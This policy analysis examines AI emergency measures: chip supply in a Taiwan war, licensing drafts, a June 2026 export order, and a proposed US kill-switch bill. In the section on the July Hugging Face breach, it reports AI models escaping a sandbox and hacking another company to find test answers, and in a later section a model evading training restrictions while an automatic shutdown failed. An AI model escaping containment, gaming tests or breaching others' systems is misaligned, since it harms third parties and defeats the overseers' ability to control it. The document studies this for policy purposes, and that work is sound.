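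To illustrate the effect on control, suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, fabs add 100 a year, and owners retire the oldest 15 each year. A government starts controlling all new sales today, but not the chips already in use.

| | Stock if output continues | Share sold under the new controls | Stock if output stops | Share sold under the new controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0% |
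| After 1 year | 185 | 54% | 85 | 0% |
| After 2 years | 270 | 74% | 70 | 0% |
| After 3 years | 355 | 85% | 55 | 0% |

While the fabs are running, controls on sales of new chips soon cover most of the world's compute, even if officials never find the old chips. If the fabs stop, there are no new chips to control, and threatening to withhold them is useless. Whoever holds the existing chips then decides what anyone can train or run. That stock would last almost seven years if it shrank by 15 units a year.

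The real flow is larger than in the example. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so 100 units would ordinarily become 330 in a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that sales have grown slightly more slowly since 2024, about 2.5 times a year. At either rate, a stoppage would leave the world with far less capacity than buyers had planned for.

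Output wouldn't fall to zero, because Intel, Samsung and TSMC's Arizona plant could keep producing chips as far as supplies of memory and packaging allowed. In the example, 15 units a year from outside Taiwan would keep the stock constant. Owners might also keep old chips running instead of retiring them, so the stock could shrink more slowly than the table suggests.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that in a war, one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip manufacturing. Even if China captured some of the technology, it would struggle to win the cooperation of TSMC's engineers. The post predicts less disruption to China's own fabs, since stopping them would more or less require bombing them.

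That would greatly change the flow of new chips. If Nvidia makes 100 units and Huawei four, and the war cuts Nvidia's output by 90, Huawei's output rises from 4% to 40% of Nvidia's. (The 90 is invented, and Huawei could also lose its supply of foreign memory.) The stock of existing chips would change much less. The United States would still have about seven times as much compute as China, and China's small output might take several years to close much of that gap. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, though, would be available to Beijing almost immediately. China's wider economy would also suffer badly, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages as the American economy.

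A shortage of new chips wouldn't necessarily slow the leading developers at first. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's compute is outside the top AI labs, so a government could move it to them. Suppose a lab uses 10 of the world's 100 units of compute, and a wartime government gives it 40 more. The lab's compute would rise fivefold even if the world's total fell to 85. An emergency proposal that assumes a chip shortage would slow training would be wrong for at least that initial period.

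It is less clear whether scarcity would make chips easier to police. With no new chips arriving, a register would get more complete every month. Anyone building a large cluster would have to collect old chips, and buying thousands of used chips is difficult to hide. But prices would rise, and smuggling is already profitable at today's prices. Governments would also start to treat chips as military assets. They might seize chips from foreign owners, move them, and keep their locations secret so that an enemy couldn't bomb them.

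Hidden chips would also make up a larger share of the stock if output stopped. Three hidden units, roughly the smuggled share today, would be less than 1% of the stock after three years if output continued, but over 5% if it stopped and their owners kept them running.

I would expect both effects, in different places.

A government at war has wide powers over companies in its territory. War would probably make a domestic cap or shutdown order easier to enforce, but it would make an agreement that relies on rivals declaring their chips to each other much harder to enforce.

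### The other four crises

A contained loss-of-control incident wouldn't disrupt the fabs, the officials or the records, so AI chips would be about as scarce, traceable and controllable as they were before it. The main difficulty would be finding out who is using them. If an AI system had copied itself to rented servers, even a complete record of where every chip is wouldn't show which ones were running it. Cloud providers' customer records would be far more useful, and the incident might persuade Congress to require them.

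Most chips would survive a destructive attack, but officials might not be able to check on them. A cyberattack would interrupt the timed signals used for these checks, and perhaps the databases behind them. A pathogen would keep inspectors at home and could also reduce the supply of new chips. The world ran short of chips as it reopened after the covid-19 lockdowns of 2020, even though every fab in Taiwan was intact.

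Unlike a war, a crash in AI investment would make chips easier to get. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand exceeds supply. In a crash, bankrupt companies would sell theirs cheaply to any buyer. The five giants would probably survive, but other owners hold 29% of the world's compute. If a third of that were sold, almost 2 million H100-equivalents would change hands, about three times the median estimate for smuggling. Export controls on new chips don't stop a US liquidator from selling used ones to another US buyer, and a chip register would soon be wrong if nobody updated it during the crash. Chipmakers short of customers would also press governments to let them sell abroad.

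If a dangerous model turns up beyond a government's reach, cutting off new chips would come too late to stop anyone from running it. People who want to misuse it may already have the few chips they need, and a rival state with such a model would have its own stock. A cutoff would still affect how many copies that state could run the next year and how soon it could train a stronger model. Rented chips are the exception, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer within minutes, while a government can't recall a chip it allowed someone to buy. If Chinese companies rent anything like 9 million H100-equivalents, ending those rentals is the fastest option the United States has, but it would first have to find out who the customers are.

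## What does a licensing regime assume about regulators and developers?

Under a licensing regime, officials examine each model and its developer and decide whether to allow the model. This is more flexible than a compute cap, which treats all training runs of the same size alike, but it demands far more of the officials.

### From application to withdrawal

The 2024 version of the Center for AI Policy's model law, which the blogger thezvi reviewed clause by clause in *RTFB*, would create a new federal agency and sort AI systems into tiers. Systems below 10^24 training operations start with no duties. Above that, a developer must register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scores 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer must stop training and report it. The model then counts as "high-concern", and the developer needs permits.

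1. **Application.** The developer applies separately for permits to assemble the hardware, train the model, hold its weights and deploy it. For the training permit, it sets out the abilities it expects, why they would be safe, and what it will do if the model turns out differently.
2. **Review.** Three officials, picked at random, score the application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators.
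3. **Decision.** They approve it, refuse it, ask for changes or attach conditions, such as outside audits or insurance. The developer can appeal to a board and then to the courts.
4. **Changes.** A deployment permit covers one version of the model and one set of users, so a substantial change to either means a new application. Narrow tools such as weather forecasters get a form of under two pages.
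5. **Withdrawal.** In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize weights or halt frontier development for up to a year, and for longer only with Congress. In Green-Lowe's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the center's director says that the emergency powers lapse after two months without presidential approval.

Anyone who trains a model after being refused permission faces 10 to 25 years in prison. Under a later version from the Center for AI Policy (2025), private auditors examine a model first, and the agency reviews their findings before it issues a deployment permit. This version also exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training.

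Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would test AI systems and report on them but could not deny approval to any. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill anyway, because it would build an institution and show officials what is happening in the field.

The most ambitious plan is *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and licensing is part of its first phase. Regulators could revoke a licence permanently and, in extreme cases, dissolve the company. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* adapts the idea for the United States. Developers would need a licence for training runs above 10^25 operations, as would data centres above 10^17 operations a second and anyone building an application on a licensed model. The data-centre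 threshold equals about 100 H100s, which would take eight years to reach the training threshold, leaving a decent margin for better algorithms.

| | Center for AI Policy (2024 version) | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | ControlAI's US brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Hardware, training, weights and deployment of high-concern systems | Nothing, but developers must join the testing programme before deployment | Large training runs, large data centres, applications |
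| Who runs it | A new agency | The Department of Energy | An independent commission with members from both parties |
| Time limit for a decision | 60 days | None | None, but automatic approval for close copies of licensed systems |
| Can officials refuse? | Yes | No | Yes |

### Four things the drafts take for granted

A licensing regime assumes that there are few developers and that the law can reach them. This is nearly true within the United States. Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, argues that it fails globally because hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries do frontier research, the knowledge is public and computing power is for sale. The last point is weaker than it sounds, because a few companies own most AI chips, but an American licence still would not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou.

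Deciding who counts as a large developer is also difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues against using training compute to choose which models to regulate, since a model's risks increasingly depend on the software around it and the compute used to run it. It would instead regulate large developers as companies. The Center for AI Policy's $1 billion exemption moves toward that approach, but a spending limit becomes outdated much as a compute limit does. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and chip prices stay the same, matching a $1 billion model would cost about $110 million two years later.

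A crash in AI investment could also let someone who has never trained a model buy a bankrupt developer's weights for very little money. The 2024 model law would cover that buyer because it requires a permit to hold weights, but a law that licenses only training would not.

A licensing regime assumes that the agency has staff and tests. The model law evidently anticipates problems with this, since it lets the agency pay 150% of normal federal salaries in many posts and provides for the possibility that reviews won't be finished in 60 days. But it also bars anyone who has worked at a leading AI lab in the previous three years from senior jobs, which rules out many of the people who know how to test these models.

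The US government already has a small testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. ArcaMax reports that a draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. A developer would have to spend ten times that amount on training before the 2025 model law applied to it. The US Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shifts some of the work from government to private bodies, which it licenses to assess the largest developers. ControlAI would make the testing institute itself the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes doing this to Britain's equivalent, on the grounds that it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body.

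Suppose, for illustration, that developers submit 15 applications every 60 days and the agency can finish ten. After a year, 30 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits six months. If a cyberattack then pulls half the reviewers onto other work, the wait doubles to a year. A draft should therefore specify whether an application counts as approved or denied if the agency hasn't responded.

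As written, the tests in the U.S. Senate bill also wouldn't show which models to worry about. The Department of Energy would have to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes any "loss-of-control scenario". One definition of such a scenario is a system behaving contrary to its operator's instructions. Read literally, that covers a customer-service bot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English. Every current system would fail by that definition, so the department would have to invent a more useful measure.

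A licensing regime assumes that developers can wait for approval. A rich developer can probably survive a 60-day delay, but one with large debts and no new lenders may not. Under the Senate bill, a developer could also use an untested model for its own research indefinitely, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. The other two drafts avoid this by requiring permission before training.

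The Senate bill has no transition period either. Developers' duties would begin when it became law, but the department would have up to 90 days to create the programme they must join. A court might excuse developers until the programme opened, or it might read the text as banning new releases, and perhaps sales of existing models, until then. Congress might want such a ban after a crisis, but it ought to choose one deliberately.

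A licensing regime assumes that the state can refuse a firm it depends on. ControlAI's commissioners would serve staggered terms, which would partly protect them from a president who wants a particular answer. But developers' fees would fund the commission, so if five developers paid equal shares, shutting one down would cost the commission a fifth of its income. A crash could remove most of that income. *A Narrow Path* is also meant for many countries, including China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and can't be independent in the way the plan asks.

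### Eighteen days in June

The United States tried something close to emergency licensing in June 2026, without any of these laws. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Anthropic then needed a licence before giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

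A US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, but did not explain why that risk called for these particular restrictions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

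Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

Both were legally doubtful. Commerce had never before treated an AI model as a controlled item, or access to one as an export. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it had none. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to Canadians and Danes as well. Legion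 LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because, it said, it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. The order tacitly assumed that the company knew its customers' nationalities, and that assumption failed on the first day. The drafts for licensing data centres include identity checks on customers, which would help if the companies had them running before the emergency.

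On June 26, a second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with certain "trusted partners", which Anthropic described as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed off until Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on June 30, 18 days after imposing it, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) attributes the decision to a Commerce review of the national security concerns. Anthropic's technical staff had been meeting officials since the first days. So the order ended through talks between one company and one department, not because Anthropic had met a published standard.

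Developers had no published standard to meet. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that the government had created a licensing regime in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get a licence. OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of companies at the government's request. LawAI, a legal research institute, likewise calls the order a de facto licensing regime and concludes that Congress urgently needs to pass a proper framework. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

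The order had some merit. It took effect at once, the company obeyed, and no new law would have been as quick. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes as fast for Congress. At that pace, the episode would have ended before anyone introduced a bill. The Energy Department's 90 days to set up a testing programme would have been five times the length of the episode.

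But the speed came partly from skipping checks that might have caught the mistakes. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A reviewer might have asked how Anthropic would identify foreigners, and why the order shut out its foreign staff for two weeks when some of them presumably worked on the safeguards that worried officials.

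This was also an easy test, because no attack had occurred, every agency was working, and the developer was an American company that wanted to cooperate. Even so, the order was blunt and had no criteria because it was written in haste.

### A dangerous model with no licensee

If a dangerous model is open-weight and thousands of people have already downloaded it, suspending the developer's permit does not affect their copies. The licensing agency can still punish the developer, if the developer is within its jurisdiction.

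The 2024 model law asks officials to weigh the risks and benefits of each open release and doesn't require them to refuse any automatically. In thezvi's view this avoids the issue, because a developer who publishes the weights can't trace users, stop them from removing the safeguards or shut the model down. An official who weighed these risks honestly would have to refuse nearly every high-concern open model. That may be the right result, but it would make the law a ban on such releases, and the ban would work only before the weights are published and only on developers who need American permission.

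Licences for data centres could help a little afterwards, since the regulator could forbid large operators to run the model. However, sixteen H100s can hold the largest open-weight models, and ControlAI's threshold is about six times higher, so smaller operators could run them without a licence. The model law makes it a crime to use a frontier model without a permit, punishable by six months to a year in prison, but the police would still have to find the users.

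The 2024 model law has a grandfather clause for existing systems. If Congress passed the law and created the agency in response to a disaster, the model that caused the disaster might be exempt from the ordinary permit requirements, and officials would have to use the emergency powers against it.

### When the government needs the licensee

During a large cyberattack, the government might urgently want AI developers to help find and fix the flaws attackers were using. An AI model good enough to do this is also good at attacking, so it would be the kind of system that needs a licence.

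The June episode suggests how officials would behave. Defenders of critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 four days before other outsiders. That decision was sensible, but it also shows that a government finds it hard to withhold a model it considers both dangerous and useful. The pressure would be much greater during a power outage. The developer could then ask for looser conditions, and the regulator would have little to threaten it with. War over Taiwan would have a similar effect, because the armed forces would come to rely on whichever models they already had.

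Licensing rules might also delay a deployment that regulators want to approve. Under the 2024 model law, a deployment permit covers a particular set of users. A developer who wanted to give a defensive model to 2,000 hospitals and water companies overnight might have to apply again and wait up to 60 days. Nearly all the emergency powers that thezvi lists restrict AI, by letting the president suspend, seize or halt it. A catch-all clause might allow a faster approval, but a drafter could add a short-term permit for emergencies. American drug regulators have had one for unapproved medicines and vaccines for years, and used it widely during covid-19.

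Licensing works best in a contained loss-of-control incident. The agency and the developer are both still operating, the government can do without the model for a while, and a frightened developer has reason to cooperate.

### Does emergency licensing protect the big firms?

Critics of licensing say it entrenches the companies that already have licences. Compliance takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. If an application costs $20 million to prepare (an invented figure), that is 2% of a $1 billion training budget and 20% of a $100 million one. Officials also have discretion over who gets a licence. The 2024 model law would score applicants partly on their resources and reputation, and thezvi, who likes much of the draft, worries that this could lock out newcomers or anyone the administration dislikes. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the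 whole approach and calls the draft an unconstitutional system of prior restraint.

An emergency makes entrenchment more likely, because hurried legislators rely on ready-made drafts and existing contacts, and large developers have plenty of both. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would write recent state laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI. These may be good ideas, but a smaller company would have struggled to get its own version in front of Congress that week.

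Supporters of licensing usually reply that small firms won't need a licence. The 2025 model law exempts anyone spending less than $1 billion on training, and the earlier version waives fees for research and open-source projects. A company that can spend $1 billion on a training run can also afford the paperwork, and at that scale the cost of chips keeps out far more competitors than a licence would.

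This answers the point about costs but not the one about discretion. A challenger becomes subject to licensing just as it grows big enough to threaten the leaders, and a slow or hostile review could ruin it then. But taking away the officials' discretion would burden honest companies more, as thezvi points out, because fixed rules would have to be strict enough to hold against companies that obey the letter and ignore the purpose.

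The June order only partly fits the critics' account, since it hit one of the largest developers. But it supports their concern about discretion, because access depended on being on a list of trusted partners. Clear criteria would reduce that risk, and drafters could draw on published safety frameworks. Large developers are already writing these, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds state laws converging on them. An expiry date would also help. The Senate bill's testing programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, although that is a long time for a newcomer to wait.

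## Would a government shutdown order fit a real incident?

A government would issue a shutdown order once a model is running and something has gone wrong, so the order can't get stuck in a queue of applications the way a licence can. But it only works if the incident fits the law's definitions, the company can stop its own system, and the country can manage without that system for a while. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, sets out such a power in detail, and this section tests it against OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026.

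### What the bill would allow

The U.S. House bill gives its powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. It covers a company that runs a large AI system, offers it to outsiders through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

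Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
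- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

All of these count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.

The company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident has occurred, the Secretary can order the company to take proportionate action. The order may require the company to stop the system from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The company must also preserve the weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance, on site if necessary.

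A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The fine for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, and the fine for other violations is up to $2 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, $20 million is about two weeks of revenue from the system. A developer that earned $50 million a day could pay the fine and keep defying the order, though the Attorney General could then ask a court to step in.

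The rule about silence suits a crisis well, because an order would stay in force even if an attack put CISA out of action the next day. Issuing the order would be harder, because during a large cyberattack CISA would be busy helping to defend the country's networks when it had to decide.

The bill's timetable could also cause a problem if Congress passed it in a hurry after a disaster. The Secretary could order shutdowns from the day the bill became law, but the duty to keep a working off switch would come from a rule that the department has up to 90 days to write. In the first weeks, the Secretary could therefore order a shutdown that no law had required the company to prepare for.

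### Thresholds that move with the market

A crisis could shift both of the bill's money thresholds. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million hours of H100 time, at the 40% utilisation that big runs get in practice. At $2 an hour, that costs about $139 million, and the bill covers the model. If a crash in AI investment cut the price to $1, the same model would cost $69 million and the bill would no longer cover it. If a war over Taiwan raised the price to $5, the bill would cover a model trained with a third as many operations. The bill refers to the "prevailing" price without fixing a date and leaves the calculation to the Secretary.

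The revenue threshold counts revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. A model that went on sale in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so on a literal reading its developer would have no duties for it until 2027, when it might already be obsolete. The sensible reading counts revenue from a company's successive models together. On either reading, a company with no AI revenue the year before would be exempt if it bought a bankrupt developer's model.

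The Secretary could fix much of this, since the bill requires the department to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that. Until then, a company could use the existing definitions to contest a shutdown order during an emergency.

### The Hugging Face breach

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. On July 8 the models began to escape the sandbox. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might hold the answers to the test. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of the company's production systems to look for those answers.

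OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". In a later technical report, OpenAI attributed much of the activity to an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not a prototype, was also involved. The breach did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data.

Hugging Face caught and stopped the intruder but didn't know whose it was. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the local police. The breach was serious, but the immediate damage was limited. A similar breach at a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

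### Would the bill have applied?

The posted draft is time-stamped 1:07 p.m. on July 13, the last day of the break-in. The victim didn't announce the break-in until three days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so whoever wrote the definitions can't have had this incident in mind. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on July 23, and a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), presents the bill as a remedy for the breach.

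Broadband Breakfast gives two reasons to think the bill would not cover this incident. The bill excludes structured testing, and the models were trying to pass a test that OpenAI was running. Broadband Breakfast also reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties, and the system mainly responsible was not for sale.

The bill could cover this incident. Its definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", and nobody controlled the environment once the models were on the public internet and inside another company's servers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, so what happened on its machines was arguably outside the test, even though the test had caused it. The bill defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing power, so the prototype doesn't need customers or revenue to qualify. Those conditions apply to the covered company,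 and OpenAI easily meets them through its other models. Officials could also point to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI sells it.

The phrase "or other structured testing" weakens this argument. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that, among other requirements, takes place in a controlled environment. "Other" structured testing must therefore fail at least one of those requirements, and that could be the controlled environment. The exclusion would then cover a test that had got out of control.

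The models' goal may also not qualify, because a loss-of-control scenario requires one that the developer did not intend. OpenAI wanted the models to solve the test, but not by the method they used. However, the bill's examples include a system that alters safety restrictions without permission, and breaking out of a sandbox is close to that.

A court could go either way. The better reading seems to be that the breach is covered, because an exclusion for tests makes little sense once a test is harming a third party. But the Secretary would have to rely on that reading within hours, and the company's lawyers could respond that the exclusion's wording favors them, which it does.

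The exclusion is useful because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they would test less if every time they succeeded it led to a report and a possible shutdown. The exclusion could still serve that purpose if it stopped applying when a test affects somebody else's systems.

The sponsors' press release also cites the June dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill fits that case even less well, because officials were worried about what attackers might do with the models, and the bill allows an order only after a covered incident "has occurred". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, says in the same release that the government could act on a credible risk of catastrophe, but the bill mentions credible risk only in its instructions for designing off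 switches.

### An order needs a name on it

Suppose the bill had been law in July and did cover the breach. The timeline shows how little an order could have done.

| July 2026 | What happened | What the bill would have offered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's models reach the internet | Nothing, because nobody in charge knows |
| 11–13 | The models break into Hugging Face | Nothing, for the same reason |
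| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent | No order, because nobody knows which company to send it to |
| 19–20 | OpenAI notices, makes the connection and starts containment | An order becomes possible if OpenAI calls the department |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public | An order becomes possible in any case |
| 28 | OpenAI says it has deactivated the prototype | Little left to shut down |

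If the 15 days had started on July 20, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4, a week after the company announced that the prototype was off. Fifteen days is a reasonable deadline for a careful written account but far too long to wait for a warning.

The shutdown power implicitly assumes that somebody can quickly tell which system is responsible. In July, OpenAI took six days after the break-in ended to notice suspicious activity on its own network. Booth quotes an OpenAI employee who says that, by default, the company doesn't monitor models under evaluation. Responders to a destructive attack might take longer, because human attackers try to hide which tools they use. Some of those tools might also be open-weight models, which no company could be ordered to shut down.

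The bill might do more good as a reporting law. Booth notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the breach. The California and New York laws apply only when an incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The House bill sets lower thresholds and also covers loss of control that harms nobody. But its testing exclusion applies to reports as well as orders, so on the narrow reading OpenAI still would not have had to report the breach.

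### Can the company carry out the order?

On September 20, 2026, another internal OpenAI model got around the restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and it took staff another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand.

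The incident was less serious than the July one, and OpenAI did stop the run. Two and a half hours also matters little for a government order, which would probably take longer than that to write. The failure is worrying because OpenAI had already strengthened its security after the Hugging Face incident. Few companies can have had better reason to check their off switches. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades were not enough.

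Switching off a product seems easier. Anthropic cut off two models worldwide when the Commerce Department's order arrived in June. Companies can also switch off internal models when they are watching them closely. OpenAI described a case before the Hugging Face disclosure in which it saw unwanted behaviour from an internal model, paused access, improved the safeguards and then restored access.

The evidence therefore supports the assumption for the systems the bill most clearly covers, but less well for models still in training. The bill doesn't name training among the actions an order may require. But these are actions an order "may include", so the Secretary could still try to stop a training run, and the phrase "shut down such technology" might be broad enough to cover one. A developer would reply that Congress listed four powers over access and operation and left out an obvious fifth,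 over training. OpenAI halted training of its strongest models after the September failure, but it did so voluntarily. The halt left ChatGPT and OpenAI's public interface for developers running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

The bill is also surprisingly lenient about shutdown switches that fail. It requires companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut a system down, but it doesn't require them to practise using it. Under another clause, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed on the day of an order might repair it three weeks later and face no penalty. This grace period is fair for paperwork errors, but it removes much of the reason to test the switch beforehand.

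If a model copied its weights to rented servers, or thieves stole them, the developer could fully obey a shutdown order while the copy kept running. The bill lets the department investigate and issue subpoenas, but emergency orders can go only to a covered company, and the firm renting out the servers may not be one.

### Who would lose the system?

A shutdown order also assumes that the country can do without the system. Businesses raised this problem immediately, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concern about whether firms could keep operating after an order. For a hospital, telephone network or benefits agency that depends on a model, the order would cause an outage with little or no warning.

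The bill requires CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on off switches. CISA must also consider requiring a way to slow a system down, disable one of its abilities, or move its users to a backup or an earlier version. But the clause on emergency orders doesn't mention the harm an order might do. It requires only that the action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. No clause requires critical services to list the AI systems they rely on, so the Secretary might not learn who depended on a model until after it was switched off.

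The harm from shutting down a model could easily exceed the $100 million threshold for an incident. If ten million office workers each lost half an hour a day, at $40 an hour, the outage would cost $200 million a day. These figures are invented but plausible for a very popular model. The harm to hospitals is harder to estimate in dollars. A hospital that uses a model to sort scans by urgency can go back to reading them in order of arrival for a day or two if it has enough radiologists. During a pandemic it might not have enough, so a crisis can increase dependence on AI just when the government orders a shutdown.

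An earlier version of the same model is the most convenient fallback, but it probably runs on the same developer's servers and was trained in a similar way. If the problem is a stolen password at the developer, or bad behaviour that several generations of models learned, the older version may be affected too. A different company's model would be safer, provided the hospital had already connected it to its systems and checked that it worked.

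In the Hugging Face case, the disruption to customers would have depended on which of OpenAI's two models the order named. Shutting down the prototype would not have affected them, because they had never had access to it. Shutting down GPT-5.6 Sol would have disrupted every organisation using it and achieved much less, because the customers' version had safeguards that the models in the test lacked, and so was not running under the conditions that led to the breach. An official in a hurry could easily have named GPT-5.6 Sol because it was the model named in the news.

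### Responders who need AI themselves

Hugging Face's security team used AI to reconstruct what the intruder had done in the July attack from a large volume of logs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours instead of the usual days. The team first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. So the team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

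Fortune (2026) reports that the blocked model came from a leading American AI company. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped defend it.

This is one company's experience, but it shows a problem with several emergency proposals. A shutdown order for a commercial model would take it away from defenders who had permission to use it. After the breach, OpenAI gave Hugging Face such permission and helped its staff use OpenAI's models to strengthen their defences. If the Secretary had shut those models down as a precaution, Hugging Face would have lost some of that help.

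Open-weight models, by contrast, would keep working after the order. That is a serious problem if the model is dangerous, but it helps a company responding to an incident, because a copy on its own server doesn't depend on the developer, the developer's filters or an internet connection. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model "vetted and ready before an incident", SC Media reports. An emergency ban on possessing powerful open-weight models would take away this backup unless it exempted defenders.

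The backup could fail in a different crisis. During a war over Taiwan, American hospitals and power companies might not be allowed to use a Chinese model, or might not trust it. They would need to have already installed an American or European model that was good enough.

### Emergency powers in Britain

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has proposed emergency powers over AI for the British government. Britain already has a general emergency law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations on almost any subject if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Such damage includes disruption to energy, money, communications and health services, so a large AI incident could qualify whether or not it began in a test.

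The 2004 act has a clear advantage over the American bill because it applies when an emergency "is about to occur", so ministers needn't wait for the harm. It also has tighter limits. Its regulations lapse after 30 days, whereas the American bill sets no end date for a shutdown order. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and ministers must show that the need is urgent and that ordinary law may not be enough.

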